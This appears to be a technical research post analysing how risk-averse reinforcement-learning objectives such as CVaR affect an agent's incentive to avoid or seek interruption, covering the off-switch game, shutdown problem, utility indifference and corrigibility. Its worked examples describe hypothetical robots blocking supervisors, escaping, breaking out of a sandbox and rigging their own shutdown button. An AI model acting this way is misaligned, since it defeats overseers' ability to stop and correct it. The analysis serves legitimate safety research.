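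Entropic risk ranks gambles as the utility function 1 − exp(−βw) does, where w is wealth. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems towards this function as a safety measure, partly because such a system would not take more risks as it grew richer. This caution would discourage a system from resisting humans if resisting were the gamble, but in the ten-step example the gamble is leaving the supervisor alone.

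### When an accident is worse than a stop

So far the stop has been the worst outcome. Suppose that a further tenth of runs end in an accident with a return of −20, whatever the supervisor does. The average return is 6.5 with the stops and 7 without them, so the risk-neutral learner would still sacrifice up to 0.5 of return to avoid the stops. CVaR at level 0.1 is −20 with or without the stops, and sacrificing any return would lower it, so a learner that maximizes this CVaR would not sacrifice any.

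A learner with α = 0.2 still pays 2.5, because accidents fill only half of its tail and interrupted runs fill the rest. With q as the probability of an accident, the break-even cost is

L × min(p, α − q)/α

if α is larger than q, and zero otherwise. In this example it is highest at α = 0.2, so greater caution first strengthens the incentive and then removes it. The entropic learner with parameter 1 also gives up almost all interest in the supervisor: its price falls from 2.76 to less than a billionth.

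The incentive can return as the robot improves. If training halves the accident rate to 5 per cent, the learner with α = 0.1 will give up as much as 2.5 in reward to avoid a stop, and if accidents disappear it will again give up as much as 5. Since a tail objective rewards the learner for eliminating its worst outcomes, the robot may start to avoid supervisors only after it has become good at its job, so a test early in training would miss this behaviour.

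Supervisors usually have a reason to step in. Suppose that every interrupted run would otherwise have ended at −20, and that there are no other accidents. Blocking the interruption now changes the return from 5 to −20. To keep the supervisor, the risk-neutral learner would give up to 2.5 in return, the learner with α = 0.2 up to 12.5, and the learner with α = 0.1 up to 25. The same factor of 1/α now multiplies the value of keeping the supervisor.

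Real supervisors also raise false alarms. If each useful stop gains 25 and each false alarm loses 5, a risk-neutral learner that must accept all stops or none accepts them when more than one in six prevents an accident. CVaR gives the same threshold for any α of 0.1 or more, because the tail then contains all the runs affected by the choice. For smaller α the threshold falls, to one in 12 at α = 0.05 and one in 60 at α = 0.01.

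However, the learner needs information about the accidents. If a supervisor always steps in early enough, the log contains returns of 5 and 10 but none of −20. A learner that relies on this log will treat the stops as a pure loss. With α = 0.1, it will give up as much as 5 in return to remove the supervisor, even though the supervisor is saving it 25.

Attempts at avoidance can also go wrong. Suppose that blocking the supervisor does not itself reduce the return, but in one run out of a hundred the attempt causes an accident with a return of −20. The average return is 9.7 if the robot tries and 9.5 if it does not, so the risk-neutral learner tries. The learner with α = 0.1 also tries, because it values trying at 7 and accepting the stops at 5. With α = 0.05, trying is worth only 4, so the learner does not try. The risk-neutral learner accepts a failure rate of up to one in 60, and so does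 any CVaR learner with α of at least 0.1. A moderately cautious learner will therefore give up more guaranteed return than the risk-neutral learner to avoid interruption, but it tolerates the same failure rate. The tolerated rate drops only when α is smaller than the probability of interruption.

Forethought's case for risk aversion assumes that a rebellion may fail. In its example, an AI can rebel with a 50 per cent chance of success, or cooperate with a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay it as promised. If the AI's utility function is 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is in dollars, an offer of about $394 makes cooperation the better choice, however much a successful rebellion would bring. A risk-neutral AI with even odds of taking over the universe would want more than half of it to cooperate, even if it trusted the offer completely. Forethought accepts that the argument fails for an AI that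 is nearly sure of success. The argument therefore doesn't cover Saklakov's model, where taking control never fails, or the robot with its reliable detour.

### When stopping is better than continuing

A stop is a loss only if the learner would have collected positive reward afterwards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed this for AIXI and related agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no further observations or rewards. They prove that, for an agent that maximises average return, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0, even if the agent's model doesn't explicitly include such a state.

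Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change the best policy, because the reward for being dead stays at zero while all the others move. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would leave the best policy unchanged.

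Suppose that the ten-step robot loses 1 per step instead of earning 1, as designers often arrange when they want a task finished quickly. A full run returns −10 and an interrupted one −5. The risk-neutral learner expects −9.5, so it would sacrifice up to 4.5 units of return to make the stop certain. The CVaR learner with α = 0.1 would sacrifice up to 5. If the alternative is never being stopped, the risk-neutral learner would sacrifice up to 0.5 to keep its one-in-ten chance of a stop, but the CVaR learner would sacrifice nothing because the interrupted runs lie outside its tail.

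Martin and colleagues proved their theorems for average return. The argument about non-negative rewards mostly carries over to CVaR because the weights in CVaR's dual form are never negative, so raising some returns and lowering none cannot reduce CVaR. If continuing can only add reward, a CVaR learner never strictly prefers to stop, but it may be indifferent. For example, at α = 0.1, continuing and stopping have the same value if a tenth of the continued runs earn nothing more.

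Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent given such rewards would terminate itself once it became capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They add that an agent seeking its own destruction is also a safety risk. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) develops a related design in which the AI's aim is to reach its own shutdown button. It can gain access immediately by breaking out of an inner sandbox, or earn access by completing tasks. However, people may be tempted to keep using a productive AI instead of letting it shut down.

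Agents are rarely indifferent to being stopped. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. For the risk-neutral robot, only L = 0 removes both incentives. Designers aim for this when they compensate a learner for lost reward.

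The learner's estimate of p also matters. Martin and colleagues show that as AIXI survives in a risky environment, it assigns an ever higher probability to its continued survival, because it never observes its own death and so sees only evidence of safety. A continuing learner with no record of its past stops could similarly estimate p as close to zero and give up almost no reward to prevent an interruption. If the software logs each stop as a termination, the learner has evidence that p is above zero, and therefore an incentive to avoid interruption.

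An early end can also spare a learner from losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant whose user leaves once their accumulated satisfaction runs out. The user has 10 points left with one round to go. Asking for more detail gains 1 point for certain. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer has the best average, 7 points against 4.5 for the very detailed one. But the assistant can lose at most the 10 points that remain, which raises the averages to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the very detailed one, so it gives the very detailed answer.

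A tail objective does not necessarily correct this, because a learner can be cautious only about losses that the log contains. If losses stop at 10 points, CVaR at level 0.2, computed here from the same figures, is 5 for the detailed answer, 0 for the moderate answer and 1 for asking. If the full losses counted, the values would be −17.5, −5 and 1, in the same order, and the assistant would ask.

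### The off-switch game

In most of these examples the supervisor presses the button with a fixed probability. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person whose decision depends on the robot's planned action. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, but it does not know the utility U of that action. It can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the person knows U and the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

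A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring therefore yields max(U, 0), which is U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot maximising average utility never loses by deferring, and that it strictly gains if it gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

The first half of the result also holds for CVaR. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Since CVaR cannot fall when no outcome gets worse, deferring is never worth less to a CVaR learner than acting at once or switching itself off. The learner doesn't have to value the person's wishes beyond using their utility as its return.

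*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Under CVaR at level 0.2, booking is worth 0 and asking 2.5. At level 0.1, the values are −5 and 0. The gain from asking thus rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and then to 5. These figures match the break-even costs in the ten-step example, but here they measure how much value Rob would give up to keep the switch.

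At α = 0.1, asking is no longer strictly better than every alternative, because asking and doing nothing are both worth 0. This happens whenever the chance that the action is worthless or harmful is at least α. A very cautious robot may then switch itself off without proposing anything, which is safe but useless to Alice.

If the person presses the switch at random, deferring loses its advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning. The robot gets a mixture of U and 0, whose average cannot exceed that of the better option. Under CVaR, the robot also has no reason to defer. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula maximizes an ordinary average over a threshold c, and choosing c separately for U and 0 cannot lower the result. The CVaR of the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the CVaRs of U and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

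Asking a rational person for approval may not be worthwhile for a CVaR learner if that person is poorly informed. Suppose the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, and Alice knows no more about it than Rob does. If she goes by the average, 10, she will approve the booking. A CVaR learner with α = 0.2 values the approved booking at −30, so by its own measure it does better to do nothing than to ask. Neth raises the related problem that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse even free information, because it could mislead them.

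Alice's mistakes can matter less to Rob under a tail objective than under a risk-neutral one. In the example with values from −10 to 90, Neth calculates that a risk-neutral Rob should book without asking if Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. For CVaR at level 0.2, the threshold is about 8 per cent. It is higher because most of Alice's mistakes would be refusals of a hotel she would have liked, and losing those good outcomes has little effect on the tail.

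Caution has the opposite effect on a robot that is sure its action is good, giving it more reason not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot should defer only to a perfectly rational person. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. If the ten-step robot is certain that its last five steps are worth 5, and a supervisor wrongly stops it one time in ten, deferring lowers its average return by 0.5. At α = 0.1, deferring lowers its tail objective by 5, as much as if the supervisor stopped it every time.

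## Whether off-policy protection survives a tail objective

The break-even costs assume that stops lower the returns a learner optimises. Whether an action override does this depends on the algorithm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, gives the usual reason why Q-learning ignores overrides: off-policy algorithms are unaffected by the policy that produced their data. This reason does not mention averages, so it might hold for any measure of risk.

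Four kinds of method aim to optimize CVaR. Three update their estimates from one step to the next and, in their basic form, exclude the supervisor's overrides from those estimates. The fourth adjusts the policy using the worst complete episodes, including whatever the supervisor did in them. All four take terminations into account.

### A running target

Static CVaR applies once, to the return of the whole episode. It is hard to optimise step by step because the best next action depends on the reward so far. A robot that has already collected a lot of reward can take a gamble that could put a robot with less reward in the tail.

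Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solved this problem by adding one number to the state. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR contains a trial threshold c, and for a fixed c the learner only has to minimise the average shortfall below it. After a reward r, the rest of the episode has to reach

c′ = (c − r)/γ

The learner keeps this number as a running target. Without discounting, a target of 10 becomes 9 after a reward of 1. Bäuerle and Ott proved that a policy that uses only the state and the running target can do as well as one that uses the whole history of the episode. The learner then picks the starting target that gives the highest CVaR.

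In their version, the learner gets no feedback until the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the feedback over the episode. Written with the target c, each step earns

credit = max(c, 0) − max(c − r, 0)

A positive reward therefore counts only as far as it closes the gap to the target. If the robot needs 0.4 more, a reward of 1 counts as 0.4, and later rewards count for nothing. The Q-learning update becomes

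Q(s, c, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, c, a) + η [ credit + γ max_b Q(s′, c′, b) ]

As in ordinary Q-learning, the term in square brackets uses the best next action rather than the forced one, so the override does not enter the estimate at any α. But a termination removes the second term in the brackets, so the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned.

Muni and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learner does not need to repeat this for every possible target, because it can work out from one observed reward and next state what would have happened under any target. It therefore updates for all targets at once.

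Overrides can still affect behaviour through the running target. Suppose the ten-step robot starts with a target of 10. After six uninterrupted steps it has earned 6 and needs 4 more. It can keep working for a certain 4, or try a shortcut that returns 5 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise. Working leaves no shortfall, while the shortcut leaves an average shortfall of 0.6, so the robot keeps working. If a supervisor had made it wait for one of the six steps, it would have earned 5 and would need 5 more. Working would then leave a shortfall of 1, while the shortcut would leave an average of 0.7, so the robot would take the shortcut.

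The pause has thus made a cautious robot take more risk, although its estimates have not changed. Orseau and Armstrong's definition allows this if success is measured by the shortfall below the running target, because the definition compares policies starting from the situation in which the interruption left the robot.

Interruptions can also affect learning through the starting target. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) describes a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for a target and resetting the target to the α-quantile of that policy's returns. If those returns come from a log, they reflect the interruptions recorded in it.

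Suppose one route returns 8 in 98 per cent of runs and 2 in the rest, while another returns 12 in 80 per cent of runs and 5 in the rest. At α = 0.2 their CVaRs are 7.4 and 5, so the first route is better, and its correct target is 8. Now suppose stops reduce the return from 8 to 5 in 30 per cent of all runs. The 20 per cent quantile of the logged returns drops to 5. With 5 as the target, only the first route ever falls short, so the learner switches to the second, which is worse. Muni and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the starting target from the learned values instead of the logged returns.

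### Nested CVaR and a 2 per cent chance of stopping

Nested CVaR applies the risk measure at every step. Its equation replaces the average in Q-learning with CVaR:

D(s, a) = CVaR at level α of [ r + γ max_b D(s′, b) ]

Lim and Malik note that each application of the right-hand side multiplies any error by at most γ, so the equation has a single solution. The forced action does not appear in the equation, so overrides do not affect the solution. A termination does appear, as a next state with value zero, and CVaR can multiply its probability by up to 1/α at each step. Learning from samples is harder than in Q-learning because averaging the targets does not give their CVaR, so the learner also has to estimate how the targets for each action vary.

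In another invented example, a robot can collect up to ten undiscounted rewards of 1. After each reward, there is a 2 per cent chance that a supervisor ends the episode. For comparison, suppose the supervisor instead makes the robot lose one reward with the same probability at each step, and the episode continues.

| What the learner counts | Average | Nested CVaR, α = 0.1 | Static CVaR, α = 0.1 |
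|---|---|---|---|
| Terminations | 9.15 | 4.46 | 3.08 |
| One-step overrides | 9.80 | 8.00 | 8.83 |
| No overrides (off-policy update) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Nested CVaR values the return as if the chance of termination at every step were 20 per cent instead of 2, which gives a value of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = 4.46. To make termination impossible, the robot would give up to 0.85 of return under the average-return objective, 5.54 under nested CVaR and 6.92 under static CVaR.

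Static CVaR is lower because it averages over the worst tenth of complete episodes. Episodes that end after one reward fill 2 percentage points of that tenth. The other 8 points come from the 98 per cent of episodes that continue, so the tail is now the worst 8.2 per cent of those. After five rewards, it is the worst 0.4 per cent of the episodes still running. As the tail shrinks, the weighted chance of a stop rises from 20 per cent after the first reward to 82 per cent after the fifth and 100 per cent after the sixth. Nested CVaR uses a full tenth again at each step.

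The order is reversed for overrides because several can occur in one episode. Nested CVaR multiplies the probability of each override by ten, so it heavily weights episodes with many overrides, whereas static CVaR can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most ten. Lim and Malik also argue, with their own examples, that nested CVaR can be too optimistic as well as too cautious.

Another approach to computing static CVaR tracks how the tail shrinks, adding the current tail fraction to the state instead of a running target. Chow and colleagues proposed such an algorithm in 2015, and many researchers adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can fail to find the best policy, however finely it divides the tail fractions.

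The method gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy, as in the 2 per cent example, where the robot has nothing to decide. It goes wrong when it also optimises the actions. Static CVaR requires the learner to commit to a policy before the worst weights apply. The algorithm instead picks the best action for each set of weights, so its estimate can exceed what any real policy achieves. A learner that uses this method can ignore overrides and still settle on the wrong policy. Hau and colleagues add that methods with a running target do not have this flaw.

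### Choosing actions with a distributional critic

A distributional critic learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to estimate any quantile of this distribution. To act cautiously, the learner can average only the lowest quantiles for each action and take the action with the highest average.

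The learner computes the target for each observed action by finding the action with the highest CVaR in the next state, discounting that action's return distribution and adding the reward just received. The target does not use the forced action, so the critic does not account for overrides. If the episode is terminated, the target uses a future return of zero.

However, Lim and Malik proved that this method can fail to find the best policy under either static or nested CVaR. One of their counterexamples applies directly to a robot and a supervisor. Suppose the robot meets the supervisor on 30 per cent of its shifts, and the supervisor stops it in 30 per cent of those meetings. A shift returns 0 if the robot is stopped and 1 otherwise, except that the robot can escape when it meets the supervisor, for a guaranteed return of 0.01.

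The chance of a stop at that moment is larger than α = 0.2, so the CVaR of staying is 0 and the robot escapes. But only 9 per cent of all shifts would end in a stop, so staying has a static CVaR of (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1)/0.2 = 0.55, compared with 0.01 for escaping. By following the critic, the robot gives up 0.99 of the usual return to avoid a stop, while the correct policy for static CVaR would give up at most 0.45.

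Nested CVaR also favours escape here. In Lim and Malik's other counterexample, the robot chooses at the start of the shift. The critic then evaluates the distribution for the whole shift and favours accepting the supervisor, whereas nested CVaR favours the certain 0.01. The action the critic favours therefore depends on when the robot has to choose.

The same flaw appeared in Lim and Malik's simulations. A learner chose three times in a row between a reward averaging 1 and a steadier one averaging 0.8. For α above 0.63, the best fixed policy always chose the reward with the higher average. But the critic's rule did not account for what the learner had already earned, so it still chose the steadier reward at the last step for α up to about 0.83.

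Lim and Malik's repair uses a running target to choose actions, but still keeps only one return distribution for each state and action. Under certain conditions, including that the best policy depends only on the current state, the correct distributions are a solution of the new update. Lim and Malik left open whether learning reaches that solution. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) proposes Trajectory Q-Learning as an alternative, with a convergence result that also covers other risk measures.

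*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds the running target, called stock, to the state of the distributional method. The learner can then have different return distributions for the same place in the warehouse, depending on how much reward it still needs. Muni and colleagues also discuss two approaches from 2026. One learns the value and the probability of the tail separately, but works only for episodes of limited length. The other is a new distributional equation that still delays feedback until the end.

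### Learning from the worst episodes

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly. To maximise average return, it makes the actions in successful episodes more likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, adapted this approach to CVaR. The learner runs N episodes, finds the α-quantile q of their returns, and changes the policy in the direction

(1/αN) × sum over the worst αN episodes of (G − q) × ∇ log π(actions)

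Here ∇ log π(actions) is the change that would make the robot's actions in that episode more likely. Since G is below q in the worst episodes, the update makes the actions in those episodes less likely. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) criticises the method for discarding all the other episodes.

Suppose a robot chooses with equal probability between a route past the supervisor and a detour. The detour always returns 9. The route past the supervisor returns 10, or 5 if the supervisor interrupts, which happens one time in ten. Out of 1,000 episodes, about 50 return 5, 500 return 9 and 450 return 10. At α = 0.1, the worst 100 episodes are the 50 interrupted ones and 50 detours, and the threshold q is 9. The detours contribute nothing to the update because their return equals q. The whole update therefore comes from the interrupted episodes, and it makes the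 route past the supervisor less likely.

A risk-neutral gradient would make that route more likely, since the route returns 9.5 on average. If a single parameter determines how likely each of the two routes is, the CVaR update is eight times as large as the risk-neutral one and has the opposite sign. One-step Q-learning with a running target ignores the overrides, values the route at 10 and takes it at any α.

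The gradient can also disappear. If the supervisor interrupts 30 per cent of the runs along that route, about 150 of the 1,000 episodes return 5. These episodes fill the worst tenth, so the threshold drops to 5 and every term in the sum is zero. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* notes that researchers who assume continuous rewards often overlook such vanishing gradients. As a result, a learner of this kind may avoid a supervisor who rarely intervenes but not react to one who often does.

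Even if the learner deletes the forced actions from the update, the low return still counts against the robot's earlier decision to take that route. The learner could instead reweight episodes to reflect what its own policy would have done. Episodes with a forced action that the policy never takes would get a weight of zero, and episodes that passed the supervisor without an interruption would get a weight of 1 divided by the chance of no interruption, here 1/0.9. But if the supervisor always intervenes and the robot obeys 99 per cent of the time, the few episodes without a forced action each get a weight of 100, and the estimate depends on them. The designer also has to know the probability of each interruption.

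Convergence proofs do not help here. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) proves that its algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, but if the sample includes interruptions, that policy would be locally optimal for the interrupted task. Terminations also reduce the return. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if pressing the button ends the trial, the robot still collects less reward, even when the press also switches off learning.

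### Returns that span several steps

Q-learning excludes overrides because its target contains only one observed reward before the learner's own estimate takes over. Many deep reinforcement learning systems instead add up several observed rewards first, which passes information back faster:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max_b Q(s at step n, b)

If an override happens within the n steps of an n-step update, the reward from the forced action enters the target. This follows from the update rules Orseau and Armstrong analysed, although their proofs cover only one-step updates.

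In the earlier warehouse example, one-step Q-learning values driving to the door at 0.9. The two-step target is 0.9 when the robot goes out and 0.18 when the supervisor turns it back, which happens half the time. The average is 0.54, the same value Sarsa learns.

A tail objective makes the leak worse. At α = 0.2, the CVaR of the two-step targets is 0.18. A risk-neutral learner with this leak undervalues the trip to the door by 0.36, and a CVaR learner undervalues it by 0.72.

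The designer can fix this by ending the sum at the first forced action and using the best estimate for the state where the supervisor stepped in. The sum should also stop at the robot's own exploratory actions, since they are not part of the policy the learner is evaluating. These cuts introduce no bias if the decision to intervene depends on the current state and not on what would have happened next.

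### What a proof would still need

The proofs by Orseau and Armstrong and by El Mhamdi and colleagues do not involve a measure of risk, and the convergence results for CVaR do not involve interruptions, so none of these works proves a theorem that covers both.

The result by Muni and colleagues nearly supplies the missing part for static CVaR. It requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong's exploration schedules guarantee this by keeping a minimum probability for each action. That minimum does not depend on how the learner chooses when it isn't exploring, so it should also hold for a policy with a running target. Together, the two arguments suggest that overrides do not change the estimates the learner settles on.

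A complete proof would also need a suitable definition. Orseau and Armstrong compare the average remaining returns of two policies at every moment. Replacing these averages with the CVaR of the remaining return would be a mistake, because a policy that is optimal for static CVaR at the start need not maximise the CVaR of the remaining return later.

Bäuerle and Ott give an example in which an agent can either act at no immediate cost, with a 50 per cent chance of a later cost, or incur a smaller cost for certain. At α = 0.5, an agent that avoids the later cost by luck can then incur the smaller one needlessly without worsening its CVaR, because the added cost falls outside the worst half of outcomes. A definition based on the shortfall below the running target would avoid the problem of changing objectives. But several policies can still have the same CVaR, and interruptions might influence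 which one the agent learns.

The running target can take any value, so Muni and colleagues round it to a grid. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and grid points 0.01 apart, their bound on the loss of CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.9, compared with a largest possible return of 10. Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires the gap to shrink to zero, so a proof would need a grid that gets finer over time, or the guarantee would be only approximate.

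The error bounds also assume that rewards are never positive. A designer can ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward, but must keep subtracting it at every step after the final state is reached. Otherwise stopping early becomes attractive, as it was for the robot that lost 1 per step.

A learner that tries every action infinitely often may still see too few rare outcomes in practice. Suppose that a supervisor always intervenes at the loading ramp, and that the blocked action causes an accident one time in a hundred. Under the schedule in which a million visits guarantee about seven tries, the learner would need more than 10⁸⁶ visits to guarantee an average of even 100 tries. If the accident has a loss of 20, missing it changes the estimate of the action's average return by 0.2, but the estimate of its CVaR at level 0.01 by 20.

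Neural networks create a further difficulty because they share parameters between states and usually fit the common states best. Interruptions that make some states rarer can therefore affect a network's errors in every state. In a table, each entry eventually becomes accurate even if interruptions make its state rarer. Muni and colleagues tested their algorithm only with tables.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' dynamic definition, which looks at each update separately, is easier to satisfy. All three step-by-step methods meet its condition on updates when a single learner makes one-step updates and has a log of the actions carried out. This includes the distributional critic, even though it may settle on the wrong policy. A method can therefore be immune to overrides under this definition without successfully optimising CVaR.

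### Discounting is not random termination

Textbooks often explain the discount factor as a chance of stopping. If an episode ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, the average total reward equals the discounted sum without any stops. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) shows that this equivalence fails for risk-averse learners.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.98, its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. Nothing is random, so CVaR is also 50 at every α. Now suppose rewards are not discounted, but each episode has a 2 per cent chance of ending after each step. The average return is again 50, but the worst tenth of episodes end within six steps. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is therefore 3.08, as in the ten-step example, and nested CVaR is 5.

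Su and colleagues use entropic risk to show the difference between discounting and random stopping. Their agent loses 0.2 per step, with either a discount factor of 0.9 or a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step. Both versions are worth −2 on average. The discounted version stays at −2 however cautious the agent is. With random stopping, the value works out at about −2.7 when the caution parameter β is 0.25 and −6.1 when β is 0.5. When β is above about 0.53, the value is infinitely negative because very long episodes dominate the calculation.

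Nested CVaR can also become infinite. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step and has a 50 per cent chance of finishing at each step. The average return is −2, and static CVaR at α = 0.1 is −5.25. But at every step, the worst tenth of outcomes contains only cases where the task continues, so nested CVaR treats the task as never finishing. Çavuş and Ruszczyński derive conditions under which nested measures remain finite in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*.

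Su and colleagues favour a related measure, entropic value-at-risk, because entropic risk depends on the scale of the rewards and is hard to interpret. They prove that under either measure, in tasks without discounting where the value is finite, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Such a policy needs no running target, so a pause would not make the robot bolder later. A theorem about interruptions might also be easier to prove for such a policy.

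Designers can also record a stop as a discount instead of a termination. Suppose again that a supervisor stops the ten-step robot halfway through one run in ten. If the designer logs these stops as terminations, a CVaR learner with α = 0.1 gives up as much as 5 units of return to avoid them. The designer could instead remove the stops from the data and multiply all rewards after the fifth step by 0.9. Every run that goes past the supervisor then returns 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, and the learner gives up at most 0.5 at any α. This removes the incentive that the tail objective adds, but leaves the risk-neutral incentive to avoid stops. It works only if the designer knows how likely a stop is in each state.

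## Whether compensation and same-length comparisons remove the incentive

A designer who cannot keep interruptions from affecting a learner's returns can instead change how the learner values an interruption. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. The AI could defeat this safeguard by taking control of the guard or the detonator, unless it did not care about the outcome. Utility indifference tries to make the learner indifferent by compensating it for whatever value it loses when interrupted. A later proposal leaves the loss in place and trains the learner not to compare long runs with short ones.

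### Paying for the loss

A fixed payment rarely works. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that if shutdown pays too little, an agent will sacrifice some of its goals to keep people from pressing the button. If it pays too much, the agent will make sacrifices to get the button pressed, and might do harm on purpose to persuade them. They therefore let the payment depend on the agent's earlier action a:

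payment(a) = E[ U_N | no press, a ] − E[ U_S | press, a ]

U_N scores normal work and U_S scores shutting down properly. When someone presses the button, the compensation adds the U_N the agent would have expected from continuing to work and subtracts the U_S it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility on average with or without a press, so it won't sacrifice any to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when the button is pressed, because the compensation doesn't depend on what it does afterwards.

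Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to a learner whose reward function changes partway through. Their robot is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert, but it is later rewarded for serving drinks to anyone who wears one, so it gives everyone a wristband. When the reward function changes, the robot receives a correction equal to the best average return still available under the old reward minus the average return it expects under the new one. This cancels any gain from extra wristbands. If a robot earns nothing after a stop, the correction is the average return it has lost. Recording a stop as a truncation has much the same effect in software, with the value estimate at the cut serving as the correction.

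These corrections match only average returns, which is not enough to remove the incentive for a learner with a tail objective. Suppose that continuing returns 0 or 10 with equal chance and that interruption pays a certain 5. A risk-neutral learner is indifferent. CVaR at level 0.5 values continuing at 0 and interruption at 5, so a learner that maximises it would sacrifice up to 5 units of return to make the interruption certain. If the supervisor interrupts a fraction p of runs, CVaR is 5p, so it rises with every extra interruption. The learner benefits because the payment replaces a risky return with its average.

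The incentive reverses if stopping is the risky option. A shutdown that sometimes goes badly could return 0 or 10 after the correction, while continuing always returns 5. Both options still average 5, but the same learner would now give up to 5 to avoid the shutdown.

### Matching the tail or the whole distribution

The designer could instead set the reward for interruption to the CVaR of continuing. In the example this is 0, and the learner is then indifferent at every p. But this doesn't work at every α. At α = 0.8, continuing has a CVaR of (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10)/0.8 = 3.75. If interruption gives a reward of 3.75 and the supervisor interrupts half of all runs, a quarter of runs return 0, half return 3.75 and a quarter return 10, so CVaR falls to 2.97. The learner would give up about 0.78 to rule interruptions out, and the same amount to make them certain. The designer would also need to know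 α and the reward so far, since static CVaR applies to the whole episode.

Compensation works better when it matches the whole distribution of returns, not only the average. When interrupted, the learner receives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, as it would have if it had continued. The returns then have the same distribution however often the supervisor interrupts, so the learner has no reason to change p under CVaR, entropic risk or quantiles. In practice, the designer could record interruptions as truncations and, at each one, use a distributional critic's estimate of the whole distribution of remaining returns.

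Even this can fail under nested CVaR, because nested CVaR also depends on when the learner finds out what it has earned. Suppose continuing means two steps that each earn 0 or 5 with equal chance. At α = 0.5, nested CVaR counts only the worse half of outcomes at each step, so it values the two steps together at 0. If an interruption instead gives a single draw from the same distribution of total reward, its value is 2.5, and the learner again seeks interruption.

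Matching the distribution also requires much more knowledge than matching the average, because rare accidents affect the tail far more than the average. If an accident happens once in a thousand runs, a log of a thousand runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the calculation also has to use the learner's own model of the world where that model is wrong. A learner that overestimates the reward it would have received still treats correct compensation as a loss.

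The payment's effect also depends on when the designer calculates it. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it averages 5 by watching the coin. But the agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula pays 10 for a press and the arm raises the average to 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. With payments that match the whole distribution, a CVaR learner at α = 0.5 gains even more from the arm, because its value rises from 0 to 10. If the designer instead calculates the payment from what has already happened, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do, the agent gains nothing from the arm, because the return lost after tails is 0.

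*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a related mistake. If the payment equals what the system expects once it has reached the button, the system may still gain by taking a route around the button. The paper suggests basing the payment on what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown.

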